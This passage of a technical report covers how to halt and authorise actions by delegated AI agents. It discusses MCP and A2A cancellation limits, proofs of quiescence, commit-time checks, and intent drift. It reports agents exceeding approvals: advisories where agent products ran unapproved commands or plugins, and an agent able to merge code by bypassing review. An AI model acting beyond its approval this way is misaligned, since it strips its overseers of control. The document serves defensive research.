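| Observation | What it establishes | What may still go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation acknowledgement | The service received the request and may have tried to act on it | Work already under way, and tasks it has passed to others |
| Process exit | One program has stopped | Remote tasks, timers and tokens that the program created |
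| Token revocation | The issuer no longer treats this token as valid | Work a service has already accepted, and calls to services that rely on a stored copy of the old status |

### What the protocols promise

The main agent protocols guarantee little more than acknowledgement of a cancellation. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has separate rules for short requests and long tasks. Under its *Cancellation* (2026), which covers short requests, a server that receives a cancellation should stop processing and send no response. It may ignore the cancellation if it does not recognise the request, has already finished it or cannot cancel it. The client should ignore any response that arrives after it sends the cancellation. If a purchase goes through just before the cancellation reaches the server, the client may therefore discard the only message confirming the purchase.

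Over a web connection, the client cancels a request by closing the stream on which it is waiting for the response. The server must treat any disconnection as a cancellation, so a network fault can cancel a purchase that the manager still wants.

*Tasks Extension* (Chang and McCaffrey, 2026) sets out the rules for longer jobs. The server gives the client a task identifier, which the client uses to check progress or cancel the task. The server must acknowledge a cancellation request but does not have to stop the work. After the request, the task may still show as "working", and it may end as "completed" if the work finished first.

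The November 2025 version returned the task's state along with the acknowledgement. Chang and McCaffrey dropped this because in many systems a separate worker decides later whether to honour the cancellation, so the returned state would often have been the old one. A client now has to ask again to find out what happened. The rules also allow the client to delete its records of the task as soon as it sends the cancellation, which would be a mistake if the task were a purchase. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the July 2026 revision of MCP removed the method for listing tasks, so a client that deletes a task's identifier has no standard way to find the task again.

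Agent2Agent (A2A) is a standard for delegating work between agents, which may belong to different companies. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a server attempts to cancel a task and returns the task's updated state, but success is not guaranteed because the task may have finished or the server may not support cancellation at that stage. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that trying to cancel a finished task produces an error, so the client learns that it was too late. But A2A treats the other agent as opaque, so the client sees the task's state and none of the agent's tools or plans. A task marked "canceled" may therefore have left work running at a third company that the client has never heard of.

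These promises are weak because no protocol can recall a purchase that the supplier has completed. The software that runs the agents is not a dependable safeguard either. Researchers reported in July 2026 that none of six widely used open-source agent frameworks reliably held back actions during a pause, a cancellation or a timeout.

### Evidence that a stop order arrived

The company could ask for better evidence than an acknowledgement. *Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation* (Abak, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft, would require the sender of a stop order to keep separate records of four things, none of which establishes the next: that it sent the order, that the service received it, what the service did about it, and whether the work was then seen to stop.

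A stop order that must reach several services needs a separate record for each. In the laptop example, a confirmation from the ordering service would not count for the warehouse program. Each record includes the stop order's identifier and a hash of its content, so nobody can mistake a confirmation of another instruction for a confirmation of the stop order. If a message broker between the two companies replies "queued", the sender may record only that the broker has the message.

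Each service then reports that it applied the order, that it refused it, that the order had no effect, or that the outcome is unknown. If a service reports nothing, the sender must not assume that it applied the order. A report of "applied" is only the service's own account. Abak would separately record observations such as "the warehouse sold no laptops to this company between 09:22 and 09:40". The sender may call such an observation independent only if it comes from someone whom neither the sender nor the warehouse controls. A different signing key is not enough to show this.

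Liu and colleagues, who found four gateways still open after a receiver had stored a pushed revocation, prove that such extra records are necessary. They describe two runs with identical records up to the point of storage. In one, every gateway then blocks the agent. In the other, one gateway never gets the message and an action goes through. A rule that uses only those records must give the same answer for both runs, so it must be wrong about at least one. They first found the fault with an identity server and reproduced it with OPA, a separate program for enforcing access rules.

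Abak's draft contains no measurements and does not define a message format that companies could adopt. It also does not establish whether the list of services was complete, so a company could still miss the one that runs the scheduled job.

### Root-scoped quiescence

Zhu and Wang's method tries to cover everything that could still act. Their goal is "root-scoped quiescence", a state in which authority from one root can no longer cause any new action. Retiring a root such as the manager ends everything granted under it, so a company that wanted to cancel only the laptops would need to register that approval as its own root. The method has five steps:

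1. **Retire the old authority at one recorded point.** A ledger numbers each version of a root's authority. At 09:20:00 it retires version 7 of the laptop approval and moves to version 8 in a single indivisible write. The same write freezes a list of the services and connections that work under version 7 can reach, and a list of the messages sent under it. Nobody can act under version 8 until the manager signs a new authorisation.
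2. **Stop new grants.** The ledger now refuses to issue, extend or delegate anything under version 7. If the purchasing agent tries to pass the order to a second supplier agent at 09:20:10, it fails. The sale scheduled for 09:30 can still go ahead, because it needs no new grant.
3. **Place a barrier at every service that can act.** Each service checks the retirement record and then enters a barrier in its own log. It refuses any action under version 7 that comes after the barrier. If the warehouse places its barrier at 09:22, the sale at 09:30 fails. Had the sale gone through at 09:21, the warehouse would have to issue a signed receipt showing that it accepted the sale before the barrier.
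4. **Account for messages in transit.** Every message on the frozen list needs exactly one recorded outcome: a listed service accepted it, a barrier refused it, or it expired under a deadline that someone enforced.
5. **Report a verdict.** The result is "quiescent", "not quiescent" or "indeterminate".

The third step does not depend on synchronised clocks, because the warehouse records sales and the barrier in one log. Their order in that log shows which came first, whatever the time on the ledger's clock.

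The fourth step is there because two truthful reports can be misleading together. The ordering service may report an empty outgoing queue because it has just sent the order to the warehouse. The warehouse may report an empty incoming queue because the order has not arrived. To rule this out, Zhu and Wang require three sets to match:

messages sent = messages on the frozen list = messages with a recorded outcome

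The comparison uses each message's identifier. Comparing only the totals would not be enough, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

The verdict is "not quiescent" if there is proof that something can still act or that a service accepted an action after its barrier. For example, the warehouse might report that it has no barrier and that the sale is still scheduled. Without such proof, the verdict is "indeterminate" if any evidence is missing or contradictory. It is "quiescent" only if the evidence from every listed service and connection is complete.

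The method lets the company know when the stop is complete and what happened before then. It does not deliver the stop order any faster. The barrier may take as long to reach the warehouse as any other revocation, and the sale can go through until it arrives.

If the sale went through at 09:21 and the warehouse issued its receipt, the verdict can therefore be "quiescent" even though 40 unwanted laptops will arrive. Returning them is a new action, which the manager would have to approve because the authority under which the agents bought them no longer exists.

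### Why a timeout does not count

If the warehouse does not reply, Zhu and Wang forbid the company to wait a set time, such as ten minutes, and then assume that the work has stopped. They also forbid treating repeated failed attempts as success. Abak lists several causes of silence, including a lost stop order, a delayed reply and a reply with the wrong identifier. If the stop order was lost, the sale is still scheduled, but in the other two cases the warehouse may already have stopped it. A rule that treated silence as success would be most likely to fail during a network fault, when stop orders are most likely to get lost.

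Timeouts are still useful for keeping a client from waiting forever. Under MCP, clients should set a timeout for every request and, if it expires, cancel the request and stop waiting. But an expired timeout doesn't show what the server is doing.

If the warehouse service itself cancels any reservation that nobody has confirmed by 09:45, and its clock is reliable, an unconfirmed reservation cannot become a sale after that time. Zhu and Wang accept a deadline enforced by the service as evidence, provided it also covers any work that came from the reservation. The expiry of the supplier agent's token would not be enough, because the scheduled job does not use the token.

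### Work that has other authority

The barriers for the laptop approval do not affect the furniture orders. Work that could rely on either person's approval can continue once it is explicitly switched to the other approval.

Suppose the purchasing agent booked a delivery van at 09:15 under the laptop approval, and the head of facilities had also authorised the van for desks. Zhu and Wang allow the booking to switch to the desk approval only if the van company's system makes a new authorisation decision using the current version of that approval. The booking itself must stay the same, so the agent cannot use the switch to get a larger van. Any jobs that follow from the booking, such as hiring a driver, must be switched separately or as part of the same switch.

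### A test of 17 cases

Zhu and Wang tested the method on their own implementation, a ledger kept in files. A separate worker program presented actions to a simulated service, with harmless records standing in for real actions. They wrote down the expected outcome of 17 cases, and all 17 came out as expected.

Seven of the cases concern an action that arrives late, after someone has tried to stop it:

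| Response | Cases | What happened to the late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation, which the worker acknowledged | 2 | The service accepted it both times |
| Authority retired, but no barrier | 1 | The service accepted it |
| Authority retired and a barrier in place | 2 | The service refused it both times |
| Authority retired and a barrier in place, followed by a restart or an attempt from a program with an outdated copy of the ledger | 2 | The service refused it both times |

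In the comparison of the first three responses, the worker had scheduled the action before anyone intervened, so the barrier accounts for the difference. Other cases tested the verdicts. Two with missing evidence were judged "indeterminate", and two with unfinished work or a message in transit were judged "not quiescent". A separately written checker accepted all 17 results and rejected 44 records that Zhu and Wang had deliberately falsified.

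This checks that a program follows its design. It does not estimate how often cancelled work goes ahead in ordinary use, or show that an existing MCP or A2A service could supply the evidence the method needs.

### Services that cannot show they have stopped

Suppose the supplier takes orders by email and cannot look up an order, place a barrier, set an expiry or issue a final receipt. At 09:20 the purchasing agent emails a cancellation. The supplier may delete the order at once, or a clerk may process it at 17:00. At 09:25 the company has the same information in both cases, so any method that reported "stopped" would be wrong in the second. Zhu and Wang prove that no analysis of the available evidence can tell the two cases apart, and the only sound verdict is "indeterminate".

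Services that follow the current protocols may do little better. For an MCP task, Zhu and Wang would require proof of its final state, an account of any work handed on and a barrier where the action takes effect. MCP's status query can provide proof of the final state if the server still has the task's record, which it may delete once the task's set lifetime has passed. MCP does not require the other two. A2A has the additional problem that agents do not have to disclose where they have sent work. A company could add the missing evidence through agreements with each supplier. This is realistic for a few large suppliers but much less so for one that an agent has just found.

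The verdict can also stay "indeterminate" forever if a service never comes back online. Zhu and Wang let each company decide whether to escalate or contain the problem, as long as it doesn't relabel the result. The manager could phone the supplier, or the company could block the payment, though the supplier might still ship the laptops and send a bill. For large orders, the company would do better to agree in advance that the supplier only reserves the goods, and that the reservation lapses unless the company confirms it. A withdrawal at 09:20 would then only need to reach the company's own order-confirmation system before that system sent the confirmation.

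## Checking authority at the moment an action takes effect

An order-confirmation system protects the manager only if it checks at the commit whether she has withdrawn her authorization. The commit is the last possible moment to check because the purchase then takes lasting effect.

Santos-Grueiro proposes commit-time authorization, a rule that allows an action only if at least one complete justification for that exact action is valid at the commit. A language model that is told of a withdrawal in time will often stop by itself, but the withdrawal may come after the last thing the model reads. The check therefore belongs in the service that makes the change.

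### What a complete justification contains

A justification can have five parts:

| Part | What must be true at the commit | In the laptop order |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Someone entitled to approve this exact action has done so, and the approval is still live | The manager's approval of 40 laptops stands |
| Premises | The facts behind the approval still hold | The price is still $900 |
| Dependencies | Every step that had to come first is finished | The finance department has completed its check, if the company requires one |
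| Binding | The request matches the action that the grant covers | The request is for 40 of the same model from the same supplier |
| Eligibility | The route by which the request arrived is still open | Nobody has cancelled the task that led to the request |

Every justification needs a grant and a binding. The service's policy specifies which other parts an action requires and who may vouch for each one.

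Each service signs a statement about the facts it holds. The company's approval service covers the approval, the supplier covers the price, and the software that coordinates the agents covers which tasks are finished or cancelled. The agent carries only the identifiers of the justifications and cannot write or alter the statements, so a hijacked agent cannot approve its own purchase.

One valid justification is enough, just as one valid path is enough under VERA's rule. If the head of IT had separately approved the same 40 laptops, the purchase could still go ahead on that approval after the manager withdrew hers.

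### The check and the write

Santos-Grueiro built a program called CommitGate to apply the rule. It sits in front of the service that makes the change and handles each proposed action as follows:

1. **Check the form.** CommitGate goes through the justifications in order. If one lacks a required part, it notes that evidence is missing and moves to the next.
2. **Look up the present state.** It checks the signatures and gets the current facts from the services responsible for them.
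3. **Test the justification.** It compares every part with those facts and with the exact action. When it finds a valid justification, it passes the request to the service.
4. **Check again while writing.** The service repeats the selection in the same indivisible step as the change itself. If the first justification has failed in the meantime but another is valid, the change goes through on the other one.
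5. **Explain a refusal.** If no justification passes, the result distinguishes missing evidence from evidence that is complete but no longer valid. An agent can try to fetch a missing document, but a withdrawn approval means that it should stop or ask.

The fourth step is necessary because the third step's result can go out of date within milliseconds. Suppose CommitGate approves the laptop order just before 09:20:00, the approval service records the manager's change at 09:20:00, and the supplier records the sale just after. The company has then bought 40 laptops despite the manager's change, even though every check was accurate.

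Making the check and the sale a single indivisible step prevents this. The service locks the approval record, checks it, makes the sale and releases the lock. The manager's change then takes effect either before the check, in which case the sale fails, or after the sale. MITRE recommends the same remedy for files. If the manager withdraws her approval while the service holds the lock, her withdrawal has to wait until the lock is released, which is too late to stop the sale.

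Santos-Grueiro compared several defences on three test services, which handled web pages, support tickets and work divided among agents. In 12 of the 24 test cases, the action lacked authority.

| Defence | Unauthorised actions that went through | Authorised actions that went through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| A second look just before the write | 9 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| A full check in the same step as the write | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
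| CommitGate, followed by the same full check | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

The setups in the last two rows are equally safe, so CommitGate adds no safety to a service that does the full check itself. It does provide early refusals with reasons, and the same program can serve many services with different policies.

The check also has to happen when the action takes effect. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* gives the example of a trading order that waits in a queue. The agent had permission for the order under version 41 of its authority. While the order waits, new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit and creates version 42, although nobody has edited a policy or revoked a token. A program that compares versions at submission will refuse the order, but one that treats queued orders as already approved will submit it. In the supplier's queue example, the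 equivalent point is when the scheduled job runs at 09:30.

### Combining two approvals into one that nobody gave

Checking every fact at the commit can still produce a wrong answer if the facts come from different approvals. Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a support ticket:

1. The ticket is at version 7 when an approver allows a change to its status. This is approval 3.
2. Someone edits the ticket, which moves to version 8.
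3. An approver allows the status change for version 8. This is approval 4.
4. The approver revokes approval 4. Approval 3 is still live.

An agent now tries to make the change. A simple program might check separately for a live approval and for an approval that matches the current version:

| | Is it live? | Does it match version 8? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No |
| Approval 4 | No | Yes |
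| Result of checking each fact separately | Yes, from approval 3 | Yes, from approval 4 |

The program accepts the change, although no live approval covers version 8. Nobody has forged anything, and both facts are true and current. The program makes a logical error by checking only that each part is valid in some justification, so the valid parts can come from different justifications. It should require at least one justification in which every part is valid.

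The same thing could happen to the laptops. The manager approves 40 at $900 each, the supplier raises the price to $1,100, and the head of facilities approves the order at the new price but later withdraws that approval. A program that checks separately for a live approval and for someone's acceptance of the current price will find the manager's approval and the head of facilities' acceptance, and will spend $44,000 on an order that nobody still approves at that price.

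CommitGate avoids this by requiring every signed statement to name the justification it belongs to, and by rejecting any combination of statements from different justifications. When Santos-Grueiro removed that requirement in one test, the wrongly combined approval went through.

The remedy fails if the software that prepares approval 3's justification looks up the ticket's current version and writes "8", instead of copying "7" from the approval record. All the statements then name the same justification, so the check passes even though the approval was for version 7. One of Santos-Grueiro's prototypes takes the version from what the agent observed, which was harmless only because the tests kept the observed and approved versions equal. It is safer for the approval itself to state the version, as it does in another prototype.

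Wrongly combined approvals have so far appeared only in cases that Santos-Grueiro constructed. They seem most likely in systems where several people can approve the same thing.

### When one service holds the approval and another makes the change

The supplier can lock an approval record only if the record is in its own database. The manager's approval is more likely to be in her company's system, where the supplier's locks can't stop it from changing.

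Santos-Grueiro tested this arrangement with an approval service, a separate ticket service and 300 runs. In each run that tested a withdrawal, the ticket itself stayed the same. Every defence gave the same result each time:

| Defence | Approval withdrawn before the last look | Approval withdrawn after the last look |
|---|---|---|
| None | Change goes through | Change goes through |
| If-Match, a standard web condition that the ticket is still at a given version | Change goes through | Change goes through |
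| The agent's software rereads both services | Refused | Change goes through |
| A separate step rereads both services before the write | Refused | Change goes through |
| CommitGate with a reservation | Refused | Refused |

A reservation is a signed permission that works once, for one exact action, within a short time. The approval service checks that the approval is still live and then issues the reservation, which names the approval, the action, the version of the ticket, an expiry time and a nonce. The ticket service accepts the reservation, records the nonce and makes the change in one indivisible step. In the last row of the table, the approval service refused to issue a reservation because the approver had already withdrawn the approval.

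If the approver withdraws after that, the change can still go through. In a test with a simulated clock, the approval service issued a reservation at tick 10 that expired at tick 12. The approver withdrew at tick 11, and the reservation continued to work through tick 12. The ticket service refused it at tick 13. Santos-Grueiro proves a limit on the delay:

time from issue to use ≤ τ + 2ε

τ is the lifetime of the reservation, and ε is the maximum error of either service's clock. The error counts twice because the two clocks can be wrong in opposite directions. If the approval service's clock is fast by ε, it sets the expiry ε too late, and if the other service's clock is slow by ε, it accepts the reservation for another ε beyond that.

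Suppose reservations last 10 seconds and each clock is accurate to half a second, so the limit is 11 seconds. The approval service issues a reservation for the laptops at 09:19:55, and the manager's change reaches it at 09:20:00. The supplier may still complete the sale until 09:20:06. This delay is much shorter than with the status list in the earlier example, where a cancellation took up to ten and a half minutes to take effect after the issuer recorded it. But every purchase now needs a working connection to the approval service.

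Shorter reservations narrow the window, but if they are too short, agents cannot use them in time. Santos-Grueiro ran 16 workers at once on separate records. When all the workers shared one program, almost none could use a reservation within 100 milliseconds. When each worker had its own program, about 96% could, and a lifetime of 300 milliseconds was enough for at least 99.69% in every repetition. A purchasing system could therefore set its reservations to last about a second, if its own software does not delay them.

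To close the window completely, the supplier would have to recheck the approval as it made the sale, or the two services would have to record the approval and the sale in one shared transaction. *AID-Guard* (2026) supports a shared transaction where the outside service allows it. With other services, it treats an action as authorised once it has recorded the request as submitted. A revocation before that point stops the request, but a later one blocks only future requests. Few suppliers would let a customer's approval system take part in their database transactions, so a short reservation is probably the best most companies can get.

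### Seventeen flaws in agent products

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 fixed advisories that show how approvals fail in products people use. They concern the code editor Cursor, the coding agent Claude Code, and the open-source agent OpenClaw. Each had to describe a lasting action that went beyond what a user or operator had approved. Santos-Grueiro left out forged approvals and actions that nobody had approved.

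In five cases, an approval survived a relevant change:

| Product | What the user or operator had approved | What changed before the action ran |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | An entry for a tool server | The command in that entry |
| OpenClaw | A command that runs a script | The contents of the script |
| OpenClaw | A command | The search path, so that the command started a different program |
| OpenClaw | A working folder | A link, which now led to a different folder |
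| OpenClaw | An action on another machine | The policy, which the operator had tightened while the action was queued |

The last case closely resembles the laptop order in the supplier's queue. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-35648* (2026), OpenClaw did not check queued actions against the current policy when it delivered them. The fixed version does, but as Santos-Grueiro points out, the receiving machine carries out the action slightly later, so a small gap remains between the check and the action.

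In the other 12 cases, nothing had changed. The approval had never covered what the agent did:

- OpenClaw stored the approval of one exact command in a form that also allowed the same program to run with other arguments.
- Cursor showed the user a command but hid some of its arguments.
- Claude Code was supposed to install one fixed version of a plugin, but installed the newest version from a branch with the same name.
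- An operator could approve a command for one machine and have it run on another, as OSV's *GHSA-6x2m-hqfw-hvpj* (2026) describes, because OpenClaw's approval did not name the machine.

Checks on freshness and currency alone would have missed all 12. In the case of the two machines, the approval could have been seconds old, unused and still what the operator wanted, and it would then have passed timestamp, nonce and revocation checks. OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw with a binding check, which stores the machine's identifier with the approval and blocks the command on any other machine. The vendors' classifications are consistent with this, since they labelled four of the five flaws in the table as time-of-check to time-of-use errors, and none of the 12.

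Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so other products may fail in different proportions. Santos-Grueiro also decided which part of the rule was broken in each advisory. As a check, a language-model agent separately classified 12 of the advisories and matched Santos-Grueiro's classification on 11.

Popular frameworks have similar gaps. LangChain's approval feature matches the user's approvals to the waiting actions by their position in a list, and OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, runs every waiting action once the user confirms. Neither rechecks the approval or the outside world when the action runs. In Santos-Grueiro's 12 scripted cases, LangChain made 14 changes, eight of them without authority. With CommitGate attached, it made all the authorised changes and none of the unauthorised ones. Connecting CommitGate to LangChain took 187 lines of code.

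### Cost and proofs

CommitGate adds little delay. Its first check took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer than a simpler program that enforced the same policy. The whole process, including the reservation, took 47 to 57 milliseconds, and CommitGate accounted for less than 1 millisecond of that on average. The simpler program also used reservations and an indivisible write, so these figures measure the delay added by CommitGate, not by checking at the commit. Most of the time was spent issuing the reservation and using it, which each took about 30 milliseconds in one run.

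Santos-Grueiro also proved that the design works, using Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof mechanically. The 139 theorems establish four main results:

- **Whole justifications.** CommitGate selects only justifications in which every required part is valid.
- **Safety over time.** Approvals, versions and tasks may change in any order between actions. Every action that goes through still had a valid justification immediately beforehand.
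- **Matching versions.** If a policy requires a premise, an accepted action has a live approval that someone gave for the current version.
- **Single use.** A reservation works at most once, only for the action it names, and only within the time limit above.

The results depend on several assumptions, and 20 of the theorems are counterexamples that show what goes wrong without them. One assumption is that every action passes through the check. *Guarded Commits* (2026) explains how this can fail in software development. An agent may hold the credential for merging code while a person reviews the code elsewhere, so the agent can merge it without waiting for approval. The paper's design gives the credential only to the component that checks the approval. A purchasing agent with the company's card number could bypass CommitGate in the same way.

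The services that sign the statements must also sign only true ones and never reuse an identifier. When Santos-Grueiro made the lookup report outdated evidence as current, CommitGate's first check still passed on all three test services. The proofs cover a mathematical model, not the programs Santos-Grueiro tested, and the model leaves out policy changes and crash recovery. The rule also does not limit how often an agent can use a live approval, so a company that wants one purchase per approval still needs a durable record such as CapLease's ledger.

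Finally, the policy must include every fact that determines whether an action is allowed. In one of the counterexamples, an incomplete policy lets a forbidden action through even though the check and the write are indivisible.

### Facts that nobody wrote down

A company can route all purchases through one system and choose approval services it trusts. Naming every relevant fact is much harder, because people rely on many things they never mention.

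Consider two mornings that look identical to CommitGate. The approval, the price and the request are the same, but on one morning the storeroom is empty and on the other it contains 40 unused laptops. If the policy does not mention the storeroom, CommitGate must give the same answer on both mornings, and one of the answers will be wrong. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) proves a general version of this for programs that judge an agent's actions from text. Suppose a program accepts with probability p. It is right with probability p when the action is allowed and 1 − p when it is not, so over two equally likely cases its average accuracy is

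(p + (1 − p)) / 2 = 1/2

No value of p does better than a coin toss.

Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, built and tested a system that also checks authority at the commit. When the changes involved facts it tracked, the system blocked all 4,403 invalid actions and allowed all 5,899 valid ones. Shu then tried it on 2,560 attacks designed by other researchers, and 25% succeeded, mostly because they involved facts the system did not track, such as where a piece of data came from. Shu concludes that even a verifier that works correctly cannot enforce conditions that depend on facts it leaves out. Against Shu's reconstruction of a design like CommitGate, 44.5% of the attacks succeeded, but Santos-Grueiro replies that the reconstruction's policy and final check differ from CommitGate's.

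Listing the relevant facts is difficult even when all of them are files. In *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, Hossen (2026) studied approvals for deploying software, where a reviewer typically approves one file but the deployment also reads others. In the history of 20 public projects, Hossen found 542 updates that changed at least one file the deployment would read. The approved file stayed the same in 296 of them (54.6%), so a check on that file alone would not have detected the change. One project accounted for 130 of the 296, and without it the share was 43.6%. In a demonstration, editing one line in a settings file reduced the number of approvers required for high-risk changes from one to zero without changing the approved file.

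The obvious remedy, approving the full set of files, requires someone to list them. Hossen audited 30 draft lists and found that eight were correct, twelve needed corrections, and ten were unusable, mostly because the audit could not complete them. Two coding agents computed the correct fingerprint for 61 of 62 lists but disagreed about which files to include. In 16 attempts at the same deployment, they produced five different lists, and two attempts omitted all 42 files that described what the deployment would create. Hossen recommends taking the list from the deployment tool's own record of what it reads.

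OpenClaw's developers had similar trouble with the rewritten script. According to GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026), their first fix, on 7 March 2026, tied approvals to the contents of some kinds of script. A review the next day found two kinds it had missed, and a complete fix followed on 9 March.

A deployment tool can report which files it opens, but nothing records what the manager had in mind when she approved the laptops, and people may not supply that information when asked. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) let some of 113 participants set rules for an agent in advance. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for only four categories of action, such as spending money and deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left the decision for later. The agent then carried out 148 actions that went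 beyond its task, and the participants had approved 133 of them when it asked. Yan did not study premises directly, but people who will not decide in advance whether an agent may spend money are unlikely to list the facts that a purchase depends on.

Some expectations are so obvious that people don't think to write them down. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), which tests agents on unstated requirements, gives the example of someone who asks for "Do Not Disturb" during a medical appointment but may still expect calls from emergency contacts to get through.

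Adding more facts to the policy creates the opposite problem, because irrelevant changes can then invalidate an approval. When Santos-Grueiro's test services used a single counter for all their records, any change made every approval look out of date, and the services refused all nine harmless cases. With separate counters for the relevant facts, they accepted all nine. Hossen found that approvals tied to the full list of files would need renewing after about one update in ten. If the manager's approval depended on the supplier's whole catalogue, she would get a new request whenever the price of a keyboard changed, and she would soon approve requests without reading them.

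A reasonable compromise is to treat everything on the approval screen as a premise. If the screen showed the price, the delivery date and the number of laptops in stock, the manager probably relied on them, and the system already has the values to compare at the commit. But the comparison depends on accurate records. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* makes the general point that writing a requirement into a policy does not guarantee that it is met if the system cannot reliably observe it. If a colleague put the 40 spare laptops in the storeroom without logging them, the stock figure would be zero at both 09:00 and 09:30, and the purchase would go ahead.

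## When the principal's intent changes or is distorted on the way

A check at the commit compares a purchase with a recorded order, so it helps only if that order matches what the manager wants. Even if every agent knows by 09:25 that she cut the order from 40 laptops to 25, the supplier agent may still act on the old number and buy 40. Or the purchasing agent may reword the order and leave out the new number.

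Intent drift is a gap between what the principal now wants and what the acting agent is working towards. It can arise because the principal changes her mind or because agents alter the task as they pass it on. Going back to the principal's original words will correct an agent's mistake, but it won't help if she has changed her mind, because those words are then out of date.

### When a user revises a request

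Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, built IntentFlux, a benchmark that turns existing test tasks into conversations in which a simulated user keeps revising the request. They treat the request as a set of goals, G, which the user can edit in three ways:

- **Add a goal g:** G becomes G ∪ {g}, as in "deliver them by Friday".
- **Delete a goal g:** G becomes G \ {g}, as in "forget the docking stations".
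- **Replace g with g′:** G becomes (G \ {g}) ∪ {g′}, as in "25 laptops, not 40".

By the end of each conversation, the user's request matches the original task, so the original grader can mark the answer. The grader runs hidden tests for code and runs the query for database tasks. The outdated information is either an alternative value that the user later replaces or an extra requirement that the user later withdraws. Zhang and colleagues kept an extra requirement only if obeying it would change the grade. At the end, the user asks for the answer without repeating the request.

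The tests covered eight models on 125 tasks in code, maths, databases, summarising, describing tables and calling software tools. The table shows the share of tasks on which each model earned full credit.

| Model | Final request given directly | Light revision | Medium revision | Heavy revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.592 | 0.344 | 0.240 | 0.184 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.584 | 0.368 | 0.376 | 0.200 |
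| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.632 | 0.384 | 0.320 | 0.264 |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.576 | 0.368 | 0.304 | 0.232 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.608 | 0.376 | 0.264 | 0.224 |
| HY3 | 0.592 | 0.328 | 0.304 | 0.200 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.640 | 0.448 | 0.312 | 0.192 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.592 | 0.288 | 0.240 | 0.232 |

Full-credit rates fell from 0.576–0.640 to 0.184–0.264 under heavy revision. Light revision, with at most one alternative per goal and one withdrawn requirement, still reduced the number of fully correct answers by 30% to 51%.

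Heavily revised conversations are also longer, and models often do worse in long conversations. To isolate the effect of length, Zhang and colleagues wrote conversations with the same number of turns in which the user gave the whole request at the start and then only confirmed that nothing had changed. The average score, including partial credit, was 0.778 for a single message, 0.734 for the long conversation without changes and 0.469 for the one with changes. Length alone therefore explains about a seventh of the loss. It is unclear how much of the rest comes from outdated information, because in the conversations with changes the model also had to assemble the request from pieces.

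Agents often did leave out a goal when the user deleted it. Some mistakes came from misapplying the new request rather than obeying the old one. In calls to software tools, a common mistake after a replacement was to put the new value in the wrong field. If the user changed a quantity from 40 to 25, for example, an agent might enter 25 as the number of days until delivery and leave the quantity at 40.

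### Keeping track of what still applies

Agents often summarise long conversations, but this helped little. On conversations with medium revision, Qwen3.5-122B scored 0.367 with no assistance, and 0.354 and 0.392 with two existing summarising tools. A summary can keep both 40 and 25 without recording that 25 replaced 40. It can also keep a conclusion that depended on the old number, such as a plan to use two suppliers because neither has 40 laptops in stock.

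Zhang and colleagues therefore built StateForge, which uses a model to maintain a list of the goals that still apply. After each message, it removes goals that the user has deleted or replaced, along with any conclusions that depended on them. It then places the list just before the user's latest message. StateForge raised the score from 0.367 to 0.467. Supplying the true final list instead of StateForge's estimate raised it to 0.549.

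Both results are well below the 0.778 the model scored when it received the final request in a single message. StateForge closed about a quarter of the gap, and a perfect list closed less than half. In both cases the model could still see the old conversation, which suggests that outdated text hurts performance even when the model also has a correct list. An agent about to spend money would probably do better if it saw only the current order.

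The form of the list may not matter much. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between StateForge and a plain recap that used the same number of model calls and amount of text. In a separate test with simulated delivery and travel services, changes to the request lowered the partial-credit score by 0.103, but the gap disappeared when the user restated the whole request at the end. So the manager's correction is safer as "order 25 laptops of the same model from the same supplier" than as "make it 25".

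IntentFlux tests single agents in conversation, not delegation chains. Its agents receive every change directly from the user, as the assistant does at 09:20. The supplier agent has a harder task because it never sees the conversation and has only what the other agents have passed on.

### A simple model of loss along a chain

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give a simple formula for what agents lose on the way. If each hop preserves the principal's intent with probability 1 − ε, then all k hops preserve it with probability (1 − ε)^k. The loss is therefore

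1 − (1 − ε)^k

With ε at 3%, the loss is 14.1% after five hops and 26.3% after ten. The laptop order makes three hops, from the manager to the assistant, then to the purchasing agent, then to the supplier agent, so the loss would be 8.7%.

Darapaneni and colleagues present this as a conceptual model. The 3% is an illustration, and they list the behaviour of real chains as an open question. They also use the formula in two senses. In the first, 8.7% of orders arrive wrong and the rest arrive intact. In the second, every order loses 8.7% of its details. A manager could accept the second if the missing details were trivial, but not if one of them was the quantity.

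The formula assumes that losses at different hops are independent. If each of five hops spoils 3% of orders, the share that arrives wrong can range from 3%, when every hop spoils the same orders, to 15%, when no two hops spoil the same one. The upper limit is the sum of the separate risks, and *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) recommends it for planning because it holds even when losses are not independent. The formula's 14.1% is already close to that limit. Agents built on the same model may well spoil the same orders, in which case the formula overstates the risk.

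It also assumes that nobody repairs a loss. If a check at each hop caught half the errors, the effective loss per hop would be 1.5%, and the loss over five hops would fall from 14.1% to 7.3%. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) proves that a yes-or-no signal passed between agents weakens by the same factor at every hop. A longer chain helps only if some step adds new evidence, which rewording the same message more carefully does not do.

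### Twelve facts over six hops

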